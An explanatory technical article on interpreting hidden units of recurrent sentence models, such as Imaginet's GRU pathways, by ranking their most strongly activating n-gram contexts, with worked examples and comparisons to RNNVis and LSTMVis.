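# Interpreting hidden units of recurrent sentence models by their top-context n-grams

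## Hidden units in recurrent sentence models

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a record of the items so far. In a sentence model, the items are words and the record is a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that the network recomputes after every word. Each position in the list is a hidden unit. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman introduced this kind of network in 1990, and by the mid-2010s its descendants were widely used for parsing, machine translation and image captioning.

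Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its performance on a task, but nobody specifies what each unit should represent, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. One simple way is to run many sentences through the trained network, find where a given unit's values are highest, and read the last few words up to each point. If those words often include broccoli, noodles and salad, a reasonable first guess is that the unit represents food. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, called lists of these word sequences "top K contexts" and compiled them for Imaginet, a network that learns from captioned photographs.

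### From words to a hidden vector

A sentence enters the network as a series of tokens. In these models a token is usually a word or a punctuation mark, and a special symbol marks the end of the sentence. Every word in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of learned numbers stored as one column of a matrix. At token $t$, the network looks up the matching column, $\mathbf{x}_t$. The lookup ignores context, so *dog* has the same embedding in "the dog sleeps" and in "a hot dog".

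Context comes in through the hidden vector $\mathbf{h}_t$. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, write the traditional update as

$$\mathbf{h}_t = g(W\mathbf{x}_t + U\mathbf{h}_{t-1}), \qquad \mathbf{h}_0 = 0,$$

where $W$ and $U$ are matrices of learned weights and $g$ squeezes each coordinate into a fixed range, for instance between −1 and 1. Take the sentence "the black dog is running". After *the*, the hidden vector reflects one word. After *black* it reflects the embedding of *black* together with the vector that *the* left behind, and after *dog* it reflects all three words in their order. The value of one coordinate at that point is the unit's activation, and the tokens up to and including *dog* are the prefix.

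A hidden unit's activation depends on the whole prefix, although some words in it may barely affect the activation, and never on later words. The top-context lists that researchers read usually summarize this prefix by showing only an n-gram window of the last two, three or five tokens.

### The gated recurrent unit

Elman's update has a practical weakness, which is that it overwrites the entire hidden vector at every word. Information from early in the sentence survives only if the weights happen to copy it forward each time, and training has trouble finding such weights because the error signal from distant words tends to fade. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed a remedy that became known as the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. Imaginet uses it in this form:

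$$\mathbf{r}_t = \sigma_s(W_r\mathbf{x}_t + U_r\mathbf{h}_{t-1})$$
$$\mathbf{z}_t = \sigma_s(W_z\mathbf{x}_t + U_z\mathbf{h}_{t-1})$$
$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t = \sigma\big(W\mathbf{x}_t + U(\mathbf{r}_t \odot \mathbf{h}_{t-1})\big)$$
$$\mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{z}_t\odot\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t + (1-\mathbf{z}_t)\odot\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for elementwise multiplication. The reset gate $\mathbf{r}_t$ and the update gate $\mathbf{z}_t$ each hold one number between 0 and 1 for every hidden unit. The reset gate first scales down the old state's values used to compute the candidate $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t$. If all entries of $\mathbf{r}_t$ are near 0, the network computes the candidate as though the current word were the first in the sentence. The update gate then mixes the old state and the candidate separately for each unit.

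A small example shows how much the update gate matters. Suppose a unit stands at 4.0 and the next word gives it a candidate value of 0. With an update gate of 0.9 the unit drops to 0.4 at once. With a gate of 0.1 it only falls to 3.6, and if gate and candidate stay the same it still stands at about 2.4 after five words. By then the word that raised it has left a three-word window. Cho and colleagues pointed out that each unit has gates of its own, so that some units can track short stretches of text and others long ones. (Anyone comparing papers should know that Cho and colleagues attach $\mathbf{z}$ to the old state and $1-\mathbf{z}$ to the candidate. Chung and colleagues and the Imaginet papers do the reverse.)

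Two details of Imaginet affect how its units can be interpreted. Its gates use a steepened logistic curve, $\sigma_s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-3.75z})$, which pushes them towards fully open or fully shut. Its candidate function $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into 0 and caps positive ones at 5, so activations run from 0 to 5 and "most active" can only mean having the highest value. In the GRU of Chung and colleagues, whose values run from −1 to 1, a strongly negative activation may carry as much information as a strongly positive one, but a list of the top-ranked contexts would miss it.

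The other common gated design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), keeps a separate memory cell alongside the hidden vector. An output gate controls how much of the cell's content passes into the hidden vector, whereas a GRU exposes its whole state at every step.

### Imaginet

*Learning language through pictures* (Chrupała, Kádár and Alishahi, 2015) presents Imaginet, a model of how a learner might acquire language from descriptions of visible scenes. It consists of two GRU networks that process the same caption in parallel and share only a word embedding matrix. In the 2015 version, the embeddings and both hidden vectors each had 1,024 dimensions.

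The Textual pathway is a language model. After each word it uses its current hidden vector to assign a probability to every word that might come next:

$$p(S_{t+1}\mid S_{1:t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(L\,\mathbf{h}^T_t).$$

The matrix $L$ turns the hidden vector into one score per vocabulary word, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss for this pathway, $L^T$, is the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the words that actually followed.

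The Visual pathway makes a single prediction, at the end of the caption. A matrix $V$ maps its final hidden vector to a predicted image vector, $\hat{\mathbf{i}} = V\mathbf{h}^V_\tau$, where $\tau$ is the last position. The target $\mathbf{i}$ is a list of 4,096 numbers that a separate, pretrained image-recognition network computes from the photograph. Despite its name, the Visual pathway takes only captions as input, and it does not generate them. The photograph supplies only the target during training. After training, the pathway turns a caption into a vector that a researcher can use to search for matching pictures.

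Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha L^T + (1-\alpha)L^V, \qquad L^V = 1 - \frac{\hat{\mathbf{i}}\cdot\mathbf{i}}{\|\hat{\mathbf{i}}\|\,\|\mathbf{i}\|}.$$

The visual loss here is the cosine distance between the predicted and true vectors, which is 0 when they point the same way. Chrupała and colleagues had used the mean squared error. In the journal version of the 2016 preprint, which has the same title, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017) chose cosine distance because they evaluate the pathway by image retrieval, which ranks pictures by the same measure. They also standardised each coordinate of the image vectors to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which they found improved performance.

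Both the 2015 paper and the 2017 article set $\alpha$ to 0.1. Cross-entropy and cosine distance have different scales, so this value doesn't give the relative importance of next-word prediction and image prediction. The weighting also affects the hidden units less than one might expect, because each GRU receives an error signal only from its own loss, and the two signals combine only in the embeddings. Combining them seems to improve the embeddings. On MEN, a benchmark of human judgments of word similarity, Chrupała and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.63 for the joint model, 0.57 for a model with only the visual loss, and 0.53 for one with only the textual loss. In that paper, "Visual" is the name of the model with $\alpha = 0$, but in the 2016 and 2017 studies it names one pathway of the joint network, which is the relevant sense for the hidden units.

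The two losses apply at different times, which matters when studying single units. A Textual unit affects a prediction at every word. A Visual unit that peaks mid-caption affects the image prediction only through what it passes on to the final hidden vector, either by holding its value or by changing other units.

The captions come from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) reports that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote 413,915 captions for 82,783 training images and 202,520 for 40,504 validation images, about five per image. Kádár and colleagues trained their models on the training captions and, in the 2017 article, analysed the captions of 5,000 randomly chosen validation images. These contain about 260,000 words, roughly ten per caption. The sentences are short and describe what is visible in a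 photograph, so lists drawn from them can show little about how a unit would respond to an argument or a line of dialogue.

The 2017 article adds two simpler models for comparison. One is a standalone language model with its own embeddings, which receives no signal from the images. The other replaces the Visual GRU with a sum of word embeddings, which ignores word order. Word order affects what the GRU computes. When Chrupała and colleagues scrambled the words of captions, image retrieval got clearly worse, even for the model that learned only from pictures. For a caption about "a variety of kitchen utensils", the joint model retrieved pictures of utensils, but it retrieved kitchens when the same words were in random order. Embeddings alone cannot explain this difference, which is a good reason to examine the hidden units.

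### Reading a unit by its strongest inputs

The inputs that raise a hidden unit's activation are in English, so they are easier to read than the unit's weights, although inspecting the weights would be the most direct approach. In a GRU of Imaginet's size, each unit has six rows of 1,024 weights, over six thousand in total. Half of them multiply coordinates of the embedding and half multiply other hidden units, and neither the coordinates nor the other units have known meanings.

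There is also some reason to prefer the top of the activation range, since a unit can affect the output most there. In the Textual pathway, unit $j$ contributes $L_{kj}h_j$ to the score of word $k$. The weight $L_{kj}$ is fixed after training, so the contribution is proportional to the activation, and a unit at 0 contributes nothing.

Computer vision researchers were already working this way. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) treats a single unit of an image network as an object detector, computes its activation on about 10 million image regions, and displays the regions that score highest. The regions are not averaged, so a viewer can see whether the unit responds to several kinds of thing.

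Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, turned the display into a more careful procedure. They selected the top K of 200,000 images for each unit. To find which part of each image was responsible for the activation, they covered small patches at about 5,000 positions per image and recorded how far the activation fell each time. For units in a late layer, the responsible area averaged about 72 pixels across, compared with the 195 that the architecture allowed. They then showed workers the top 60 images for a unit, cut down to the active regions, and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit it. For around 60% of the units in each layer, more than 75% of the images fitted the theme.

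The closest work in language research used a network without recurrence. Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014), in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*, trained a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Its first layer contains 288 detectors that slide along the sentence and cover seven words at a time. For each detector, they ranked all 7-grams in the validation and test sets by activation, and they printed the top five for four detectors. One list consists of praise, another consists of complaints, and nearly all the 7-grams in the other two contain a negation or the word *too*, as in "too slow, too long and too". Each printed 7-gram is the detector's entire input, since the detectors are exactly seven words wide.

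Kádár and colleagues took the name "top K contexts" from the top K images of Zhou and colleagues and applied the idea to recurrent networks. Zhou and colleagues had covered patches of the images to check which regions mattered, and a convolutional detector that reads 7-grams has no input beyond the 7-gram. A GRU unit's value can depend on the whole prefix, but a top-K list of trigrams contains only the last three words, so the ranking alone does not show whether the unit was responding to them or to something earlier. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, avoided this problem by colouring running text according to a cell's value at each character. The colouring revealed LSTM cells that stay on inside quotation marks, in one case for about 230 characters, and a cell that counts down the length of a line. A ranked list of short windows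 would probably have hidden both patterns, but coloured text takes up a lot of room, and a reader cannot get through many pages of it for each of a thousand units.

Researchers continued to rank text by activation after the networks of that period fell out of use. *Circuit Insights* (2025), a study of features inside current language models, compares its own method with two existing ones that both start from strongly activating text. The first is used for the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public platform, and derives from a procedure that shows top samples with a score for every token. The second stores the 1,000 highest activations of each feature and draws 15 inputs from them at random, which covers a wider range of activations than taking the 15 highest.

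### What the assumption contains

In their 2016 preprint, Kádár and colleagues state that they rank contexts on the assumption that "high activation values indicate importance". A researcher who goes from a list of contexts to a label such as "food items" relies on this assumption for three claims: that the unit has one meaning, that its highest activations reveal that meaning, and that the network uses the unit for what the label describes. Any of these claims can be false even when the list looks convincing.

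Nothing in a GRU's training encourages each unit to respond to only one concept. A unit might activate strongly for food and slightly less strongly for vehicles. If its activations reach 4.8 in food contexts and 4.1 in vehicle contexts, the top 20 contexts may all be about food. *DUNE* (2026), a later method for separating the several meanings of one neuron in image models, still begins by collecting the top-k activations, but allows for more than one concept among them.

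Even when a unit has a single meaning, its top contexts may be a poor guide to it. Twenty contexts from a corpus of 260,000 words cover only one position in 13,000 and omit the rest of the unit's behaviour. The contexts also contain words the unit does not respond to. In captions, *salad* often appears near *bowl* or *plate*, so a list full of all three does not show which of them raised the activation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) traces many of the difficulties with highly activating examples to the fact that they show what correlates with a unit's activation, while finding what causes it requires other evidence. The list also cannot include a unit's preferred input if that input never appears in the captions.

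The ranking of top contexts uses only activations, so it can produce identical lists for a unit on which the predictions depend heavily and one that the network barely uses. How much the network uses a unit also depends on the unit's outgoing weights. For example, a Textual unit might activate reliably at food words while its weights $L_{kj}$ are close to zero for every word $k$, as are its weights to other units at the next step. Its top contexts would all fit the pattern, but removing it would barely change the predictions. A unit also has no direct effect on the output probabilities if its weights $L_{kj}$ are large but equal for every word, since softmax probabilities do not change when every score rises by the same amount.

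## Recording activations and ranking the contexts

To produce a list of top contexts, a researcher needs a trained network, a corpus and a sorting routine. Kádár and colleagues describe the procedure in a single paragraph of their 2016 preprint. Written out as an algorithm, it has five steps:

1. Set the hidden vector to zero and run a sentence through the network one token at a time.
2. After each token, copy the hidden vector into a new column of a matrix $M$, and note the sentence and position that the column belongs to.
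3. Repeat for every sentence in the corpus. With $d$ hidden units and $N$ tokens, $M$ ends up with $d$ rows and $N$ columns, and the entry $M_{jt}$ is the activation of unit $j$ at token $t$.
4. Sort row $j$ from highest to lowest and keep the first $k$ columns.
5. For each of these columns, print the last $n$ tokens of the prefix.

For 1,024 units and the 260,000 words of captions in the 2017 article, $M$ has about 266 million entries and takes up a little over a gigabyte. It is better to store all of $M$ than to save space by keeping only the running top $k$ for each unit, because a top-$k$ list is much easier to judge next to the unit's other activations.

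The procedure works for Elman networks and LSTMs as well as GRUs, and a network with several hidden layers yields one matrix per layer. In networks that also read the sentence from right to left, the backward units depend on the words still to come, and Kádár and colleagues expect such units to be hard to interpret linguistically.

### An invented food unit

An invented unit shows what the ranking does. Suppose that a unit's update gate always stands at 0.5 and that its candidate value $c_t$ is 1 at food nouns and 0 at all other words. The GRU update then reduces to

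$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + 0.5\,c_t.$$

For the caption "a plate of broccoli and carrots with rice", the unit takes these values:

| Token | $c_t$ | $h_t$ | Trigram ending here |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | (a) |
| plate | 0 | 0 | (a plate) |
| of | 0 | 0 | a plate of |
| broccoli | 1 | 0.5 | plate of broccoli |
| and | 0 | 0.25 | of broccoli and |
| carrots | 1 | 0.625 | broccoli and carrots |
| with | 0 | 0.313 | and carrots with |
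| rice | 1 | 0.656 | carrots with rice |

Sorting the column of activations puts "carrots with rice" first, followed by "broccoli and carrots", "plate of broccoli", "and carrots with" and "of broccoli and". With $k = 3$, a reader would correctly guess that the unit represents food.

The order within the list is less informative. All three nouns have the same candidate value, and *rice* ranks above *broccoli* only because it comes later in the caption and half of the previous activation carries over at each step. Its higher rank does not mean that the unit responds more strongly to the word *rice* itself.

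### Counting occurrences or distinct n-grams

Now add a second caption, "a bowl of carrots with rice". The unit reaches 0.5 at *carrots*, drops to 0.25 at *with* and rises to 0.625 at *rice*. The trigram "carrots with rice" has now occurred twice with two different activations, because *broccoli* precedes it in the first caption and no food word does in the second. The top five depend on whether the program lists every occurrence or lists each distinct trigram once, at its highest value:

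| Rank | Every occurrence | Each distinct trigram once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | carrots with rice (0.656) | carrots with rice (0.656) |
| 2 | broccoli and carrots (0.625) | broccoli and carrots (0.625) |
| 3 | carrots with rice (0.625) | plate of broccoli (0.5) |
| 4 | plate of broccoli (0.5) | bowl of carrots (0.5) |
| 5 | bowl of carrots (0.5) | and carrots with (0.313) |

A list of every occurrence preserves the corpus frequencies, but one common phrase can fill it. Listing each distinct trigram only once gives more variety and reaches lower activations, here low enough to include a trigram that ends in *with*. The 2016 preprint seems to list every occurrence, since one of its printed lists contains "vegetables on a" twice.

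Repetition is worse with image captions than with most text, because each photograph has about five captions that often use similar words. Twenty top contexts could therefore come from four photographs. Limiting the list to one context per photograph would prevent this. Removing duplicate n-grams would not be enough, since it would keep both "salad with broccoli" and "salad has broccoli" from captions of the same plate.

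If the ranking lists each n-gram only once, the program also has to reduce that n-gram's activations to one score. For example, suppose the n-grams are single words ($n = 1$) and a third caption, "a man with a dog", keeps the food unit at 0. *With* then has activations of 0.313, 0.25 and 0, while *and* has only one, 0.25. *With* ranks above *and* if the score is the maximum activation, but below it if the score is the mean, which is 0.188 for *with*.

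Ranking by maximum activation favours frequent n-grams, since a trigram that occurs 500 times has 500 chances to follow a prefix that helps produce an unusually high activation. Ranking by mean activation favours n-grams that activate the unit reliably, but the mean for an n-gram that occurs once is a single activation. A researcher who ranks by mean should probably require a minimum number of occurrences, though this removes most of the longer n-grams in a corpus of this size.

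### Window, list length and corpus

Kádár and colleagues printed contexts from the top 20 trigrams and the top 20 5-grams. If the list consists of occurrences, the window length $n$ does not affect the ranking, because the program picks the same 20 positions and only changes how many words it prints at each one. If the program merges identical n-grams, $n$ does affect the ranking, because a longer window splits one group of occurrences into several. In the captions above, *carrots* is one entry at $n = 1$ and two at $n = 3$.

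A 5-gram covers roughly half of an average caption, which is often enough to recognise the scene and makes a theme easier to see. But it also includes more words that may have had nothing to do with the activation.

The list length $k$ determines how far below the maximum the list goes. A fixed $k$ doesn't account for units' activations being distributed differently. If a unit fires strongly at 15 positions and weakly everywhere else, its top 20 includes five contexts where it fires only weakly. If a unit fires strongly at 9,000 positions, its top 20 is a tiny and perhaps unrepresentative sample of them. Printing the activation beside each context lets the reader tell these cases apart.

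A larger corpus produces a list of more extreme contexts, since the twentieth-highest activation among two million tokens will usually exceed the twentieth-highest among 260,000. The choice of sentences also affects the list. Kádár and colleagues ranked contexts from validation captions, which the network had not trained on, so that memorised captions could not influence the rankings.

Preprocessing can also mislead a reader. Chrupała and colleagues print captions that include "hanging from a UNK board", where UNK stands for any word outside the network's vocabulary. All such words share one embedding. If the program prints the original text instead of the network's input tokens, the reader may base a label on a word the network never received.

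Researchers also have to choose which units to examine, because two pathways with 1,024 units each and 20 contexts per unit produce almost 41,000 contexts. In the preprint, Kádár and colleagues print five example units from each pathway and another set of units that help predict dependency labels, the grammatical relations between words. They use a stricter rule in the 2017 article. They calculate the mutual information (how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about another) between each unit's activation and the last three dependency labels, then print the top five contexts of the highest-scoring unit in each network. This rule prevents them from picking whichever list looks best, but it selects extreme units, which may not resemble the rest.

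### Hidden state, memory cell or gate

In an LSTM, $M$ could hold the hidden vector, the memory cell or any of three gates, and each choice gives different lists. Qian, Qiu and Huang recorded all five in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence* (2016). They trained small LSTM language models, with 64 units per component, on treebanks (collections of grammatically annotated sentences) in more than a dozen languages.

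Single units in different components tracked different things. Some memory-cell units correlated strongly with the number of words read so far, as Karpathy and colleagues had found in character-level models, but no hidden or gate units did. Units that were most active at determiners such as *a* and *the* appeared in the hidden layer of the English model, the forget gate of the French one and the input gate of the Portuguese one. The English determiner unit kept its pattern when Qian and colleagues shuffled the words of a sentence, which suggests that it depended mostly on the current word.

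Another hidden unit in the English model depended on more than the current word. It was active at prepositions, such as *in* in "lives in the central area", but not at verb particles, such as *in* in "check it in". A one-word window would make this unit look like a plain preposition detector. Even a trigram list might not reveal the distinction, because it would contain only the prepositions that activate the unit and omit the verb particles.

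Qian and colleagues compared whole components by training a simple classifier to predict each word's grammatical properties from the 64 values of one component. The input and forget gates generally gave the best accuracy, and the memory cell gave the worst. This may be because an LSTM computes its gates afresh at every word, while the cell accumulates information from the whole sentence. But the classifier uses all 64 values together, so its success with the gates doesn't mean that a single gate unit would produce a readable list of contexts.

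A GRU has no separate cell, but a researcher could still rank contexts by its reset or update gate. Ranking by the update gate finds the contexts where a unit replaces its old value, which may have little in common with those where its value is high. The food unit is an extreme example, since its gate is 0.5 for every word and so carries no information about food.

The training task also affects which patterns hidden units show. Qian and colleagues trained a language model and a sentiment classifier on the same film reviews. They inspected all 64 of the classifier's hidden units and found none with a strong pattern for function words like those in the language model. Their displays scale each word by its log frequency times the absolute value of its mean activation. This keeps rare words from dominating, but it hides a word that drives a unit to 0.9 in half of its contexts and −0.9 in the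 other half, because the mean is zero.

### Sign and saturation

The 2016 preprint sorts each row "by the magnitude of the activations", which could mean the signed or absolute value. In the original Imaginet, both give the same ranking because activations range from 0 to 5. The function $\sigma$ sets this range. The 2016 and 2017 papers use $\sigma$ without defining it, but none of the changes to the original model listed in the preprint affect it, so the units behind the published lists presumably have the same range.

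Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, re-implemented Imaginet with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1. With tanh, the sign of a unit is arbitrary. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, reversing the signs of the weights that produce a unit's candidate and of all the weights applied to the unit's value reverses the sign of its activations without changing the network's predictions. The unit's top-ranked contexts then become its lowest-ranked ones. There is no reason to favour the positive end, so a researcher should print both ends of the ranking. Sorting by absolute value would mix the two ends together, and a unit that is positive for one topic and negative for another would seem to have no theme.

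Capped activation functions also produce ties. If the food unit's update gate were 1 instead of 0.5, the unit would copy its candidate and reach exactly 1 at every food noun in the corpus. The top 20 would then depend on how the sorting routine orders thousands of tied positions, and many routines keep tied items in file order. The list would still contain only food words, but they might all come from the first few captions.

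In Imaginet, a unit reaches the cap of 5 only if its candidate is at 5 and its update gate is fully open, or if it was already at 5. Otherwise it can approach 5 but stays below it. The steepened gate is more likely to open fully because, in single-precision arithmetic, it rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 4.5, while a standard logistic gate needs an input of about 17. A tanh candidate rounds to 1 at an input of about 9.

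Ties at 0 are probably more common. An Imaginet unit starts each caption at 0 and stays there until its first positive candidate. If a unit is above 0 at only 12 positions in the corpus, the last eight places in its top 20 go to arbitrary contexts that did not activate it. Ties could also affect the mutual information scores in the 2017 article, because Kádár and colleagues sort each unit's activations into bins that each hold 5% of the tokens. If a unit is at 0 for 60% of the tokens, those tokens would have to fill 12 bins, but identical values cannot be sorted into separate bins.

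These problems are not hard to fix once someone notices them. A program can discard contexts where the unit's activation is 0, report how many positions share the highest value, and sample at random from those positions. It can also break ties at the maximum activation by ranking the tied contexts by the input to the activation function, which still varies after the output has stopped changing.

Poerner and colleagues scored each input by the mean activation of a group of GRU units whose activations rise and fall together over n-grams from the corpus. They wanted to compare corpus search with inputs constructed by gradient ascent, and they considered single units too easy a target because tanh saturates so readily. Grouping also makes tied scores much rarer, because the mean reaches its limit only when every unit in the group saturates on the same input. However, a label based on the top-scoring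 inputs applies to the group, and individual units may behave differently.

### Averaging a word's effect with RNNVis

A unit's activation after a word is partly left over from earlier words, as the food unit showed at *rice*. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, present a visual tool called RNNVis that looks at the change in the hidden vector instead. Since the hidden vector starts at zero, its final value is the sum of the changes at each step, $\Delta\mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{h}_t - \mathbf{h}_{t-1}$. If the network turns its final state into a score $\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{h}_T$ for class $i$, then

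$$\exp(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{h}_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\exp(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\Delta\mathbf{h}_t),$$

and each factor is one word's contribution to the probability of the class before normalisation. The same word can cause different changes after different prefixes, so Ming and colleagues average them. The expected response of unit $j$ to word $w$ is the mean of $h_{j,t} - h_{j,t-1}$ over all positions where $w$ occurs. They describe a unit by the words with the largest expected responses in absolute value, and for LSTMs they use changes in the memory cell.

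This method reverses the nouns' ranking by activation in the first two food captions. *Broccoli* raises the unit's activation by 0.5, *carrots* by 0.438 on average, and *rice*, which had the highest activation of the three, by only 0.359, because a unit that is already active has less room to rise. The next word by absolute value is *with*, at −0.281. It has nothing to do with food, but it occurs where the unit's activation is falling after a food noun. In a larger corpus, *with* would mostly follow other words and its average would shrink towards zero, unless the corpus consisted of menus.

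A thousand word lists take as much effort to read as a thousand lists of contexts, so RNNVis clusters the words and units. It builds a graph with words on one side and units on the other, and connects each word to each unit with a weight equal to the unit's expected response to that word. It then clusters both sides together, so that each cluster of units has a matching cluster of words. Ming and colleagues used ten clusters for an LSTM language model with two layers of 200 units, trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of newspaper text. One word cluster contained prepositions such as *with*, *for* and *by*, another contained modal verbs such as *would* and *could*, and a third contained a mix of adjectives, determiners and pronouns.

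The tool also showed that the sign of a unit's activation can be arbitrary. Units 48 and 123 of this model both responded to verbs such as *buy* and *sell*, but with opposite signs. A list of the highest activations would probably have shown these verbs for only one of the two units.

Averaging over a word's occurrences discards any effect of context. Ming and colleagues saw this in a GRU they trained to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative. They compared "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with a version in which the two halves were swapped. The word *though* shifted the group of units associated with negative words much more in the first sentence, where it follows praise. Each unit's expected response to *though* is a single number, so it cannot capture this difference, which was visible only in a separate display that follows one sentence word by word.

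The averages worked well for finding faults in a model. The word clusters for the same GRU lacked obvious negative words such as *bad* and *worst*, so the user checked the training data and found that positive reviews outnumbered negative ones by about three to one. After the user balanced the data and retrained the model, the missing words appeared in the negative cluster and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%. The two accuracies may not be strictly comparable, because balancing could also have changed the test reviews.

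### Starting from a phrase with LSTMVis

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) is an interactive tool for finding the units that are active during a chosen phrase, whereas both methods so far find text for a chosen unit. The user selects a range of words and sets a threshold $\ell$. A unit is "on" for the range if its value is at least $\ell$ at every word in it, and $S_1$ is the set of all such units. The user can also require these units to be below the threshold just before or just after the range, which removes units that are on all the time.

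LSTMVis then searches the corpus for other passages that activate the same units. For each candidate passage it finds the set $S_2$ of units that are on throughout, and it ranks the candidates by the overlap $|S_1 \cap S_2|$. It breaks ties first in favour of passages with fewer additional units on, and then by passage length. The user sees the best 50 matches, one per row, with optional colouring for part of speech or other annotations. The matches can be longer or shorter than the selected phrase, so the user doesn't have to fix a window length.

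The threshold also creates a sharp boundary. With $\ell = 0.3$, the food unit is on throughout "carrots with rice" in the caption that begins with broccoli, where its value is 0.313 after *with*, but not in the caption about a bowl, where it drops to 0.25. Values far above the threshold count the same as those just above it, and strongly negative values count as off even when they carry information.

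Strobelt and colleagues tested the tool on a language model with 650 units per layer, also trained on the Penn Treebank. When they selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement", all the matches were noun phrases, and they began with different words. A selection starting with "has invited" matched verb phrases. Fifty matches to one selected phrase are weak evidence of a general pattern, so they also computed the set of active units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the corpus. When they projected these sets onto a plane, the two kinds of phrase separated.

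Strobelt and colleagues report that single units with a clear meaning were rare in their text models, apart from a few for quotation marks, brackets and commas. They found more such units in a model trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where one unit would switch on at the start of a familiar progression and stay on until the progression resolved. They explored the models with their tool and did not count interpretable units systematically. Their finding is still a reason for caution about ranking contexts one unit at a time, because the method returns a list for every unit, whether or not the unit has a meaning of its own.

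## What the strongest contexts showed in an image-caption model

Kádár and colleagues presented different evidence about hidden units in the preprint and the 2017 article of their study. The article omits the preprint's example lists and its regression for dependency labels, and it extends a statistical comparison of the Visual and Textual pathways to the standalone language model. The chapter on this work in Kádár's doctoral thesis, *Learning visually grounded and multilingual representations* (2019), has the same sections as the article, so the preprint is still the source for the lists.

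In both versions, Kádár and colleagues examine whether the two training tasks produce different kinds of units. A picture of a dog is the same whether its caption begins with *a dog* or *the dog*, but a language model also has to predict articles and prepositions. They therefore expected Visual units to respond mostly to topics and Textual units to respond more to syntactic patterns.

### Ten example units

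These are some of the trigrams that the preprint prints for its ten example units:

| Pathway | Trigrams | Shared pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | camera parts and; cords and cables | home electronics |
| Visual | group of men; team run on | groups of people |
| Visual | bowl with meat; salad has broccoli | food |
| Visual | three teddy bears; teddy bears posing | teddy bears |
| Visual | a race track; a stunt jump | tracks and stunts |
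| Textual | other cars driving; watches cars racing | vehicle, then motion verb |
| Textual | a rocky hillside; a dry river | landscape |
| Textual | broccoli on a; tomatoes on a | food, then "on a" |
| Textual | cooked and ready; tennis court waiting | readiness or waiting |
| Textual | at the end; on the shore | preposition, *the*, place |

Kádár and colleagues describe only the electronics unit and the vehicle unit in words. The other descriptions in the table are ones a reader might give after seeing the lists.

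All of the electronics unit's top 20 trigrams contain a word related to home electronics, such as phones, remotes or camera parts. With a window of five words, its list includes "cell phone calculator and gum" and "such as beads and cords". Gum and beads are not electronics, and the label "small objects in a jumble" would fit the printed contexts about as well. Every printed trigram in the teddy-bear list contains the word *bears*. One would expect this from a unit for teddy bears, but also from a unit for toys in general if teddy bears activate it most.

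The vehicle unit in the Textual pathway seems to combine meaning with word order, since a word for a vehicle is followed by a verb of motion. One printed trigram, "with passengers driving", contains no vehicle, although the caption may have mentioned one earlier. Kádár and colleagues found other Textual units that combine meaning and word order when they read 5-grams. One was active at "a dog pokes his head" and "white cat sticking his head", but also at "with a long tail perched", which mentions an animal's body part but no head or poking.

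The lists from the two pathways also differ in where the shared words appear. In every Textual list, the common element comes at the end of the trigram. In several Visual lists it can appear anywhere. For example, *cables* is the last word of one trigram and the first word of another. The training tasks offer a plausible explanation. Most of the Textual patterns narrow down the next word. For example, *plate* is likely after "tomatoes on a", *to* after "cooked and ready", and *of* after "at the end". A Visual unit doesn't have to predict the next word and only has to retain the topic until the caption ends. A simple way to test this explanation is to inspect the Textual units' outgoing weights, because a unit that helps to predict *plate* should have a large weight $L_{kj}$ for that word.

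Some of the Visual lists contain less evidence than they seem to. The trigrams "cords and cables", "and cables on" and "cables on it" overlap to form "cords and cables on it", so all three could come from one caption. The five teddy-bear trigrams could come from two captions, one with "two teddy bears posing" and one with "three teddy bears sitting next". A unit that stayed highly active for several words in a row would produce such lists, because each word is ranked separately. None of the Textual trigrams overlap in this way. Five trigrams from one or two captions are little evidence of how a unit responds to other photographs.

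The larger difficulty is that Kádár and colleagues call the ten units in the table examples but don't say how they chose them. In an Imaginet of the original size, ten units are about 0.5% of the 2,048. The trigrams listed for each unit may also have been selected, because the preprint's text describes them as the top five and the table's caption describes them as coming from the top 20. The preprint calls it a "general pattern" that units become sensitive to related contexts, but it doesn't report how many units have a readable list, so the ten examples could have been chosen from 20 readable units or from 2,000.

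In *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018) later used the same method to count interpretable units in an LSTM language model that reads English Wikipedia one character at a time. They recorded the five inputs with the highest absolute activation for each of the model's 256 units, and could recognise a pattern by eye in about 40 units (16%). This is weak evidence about Imaginet, which reads words and has a different architecture and training corpus, but it suggests that a network can have several striking units while most of its units have no obvious theme in their top contexts.

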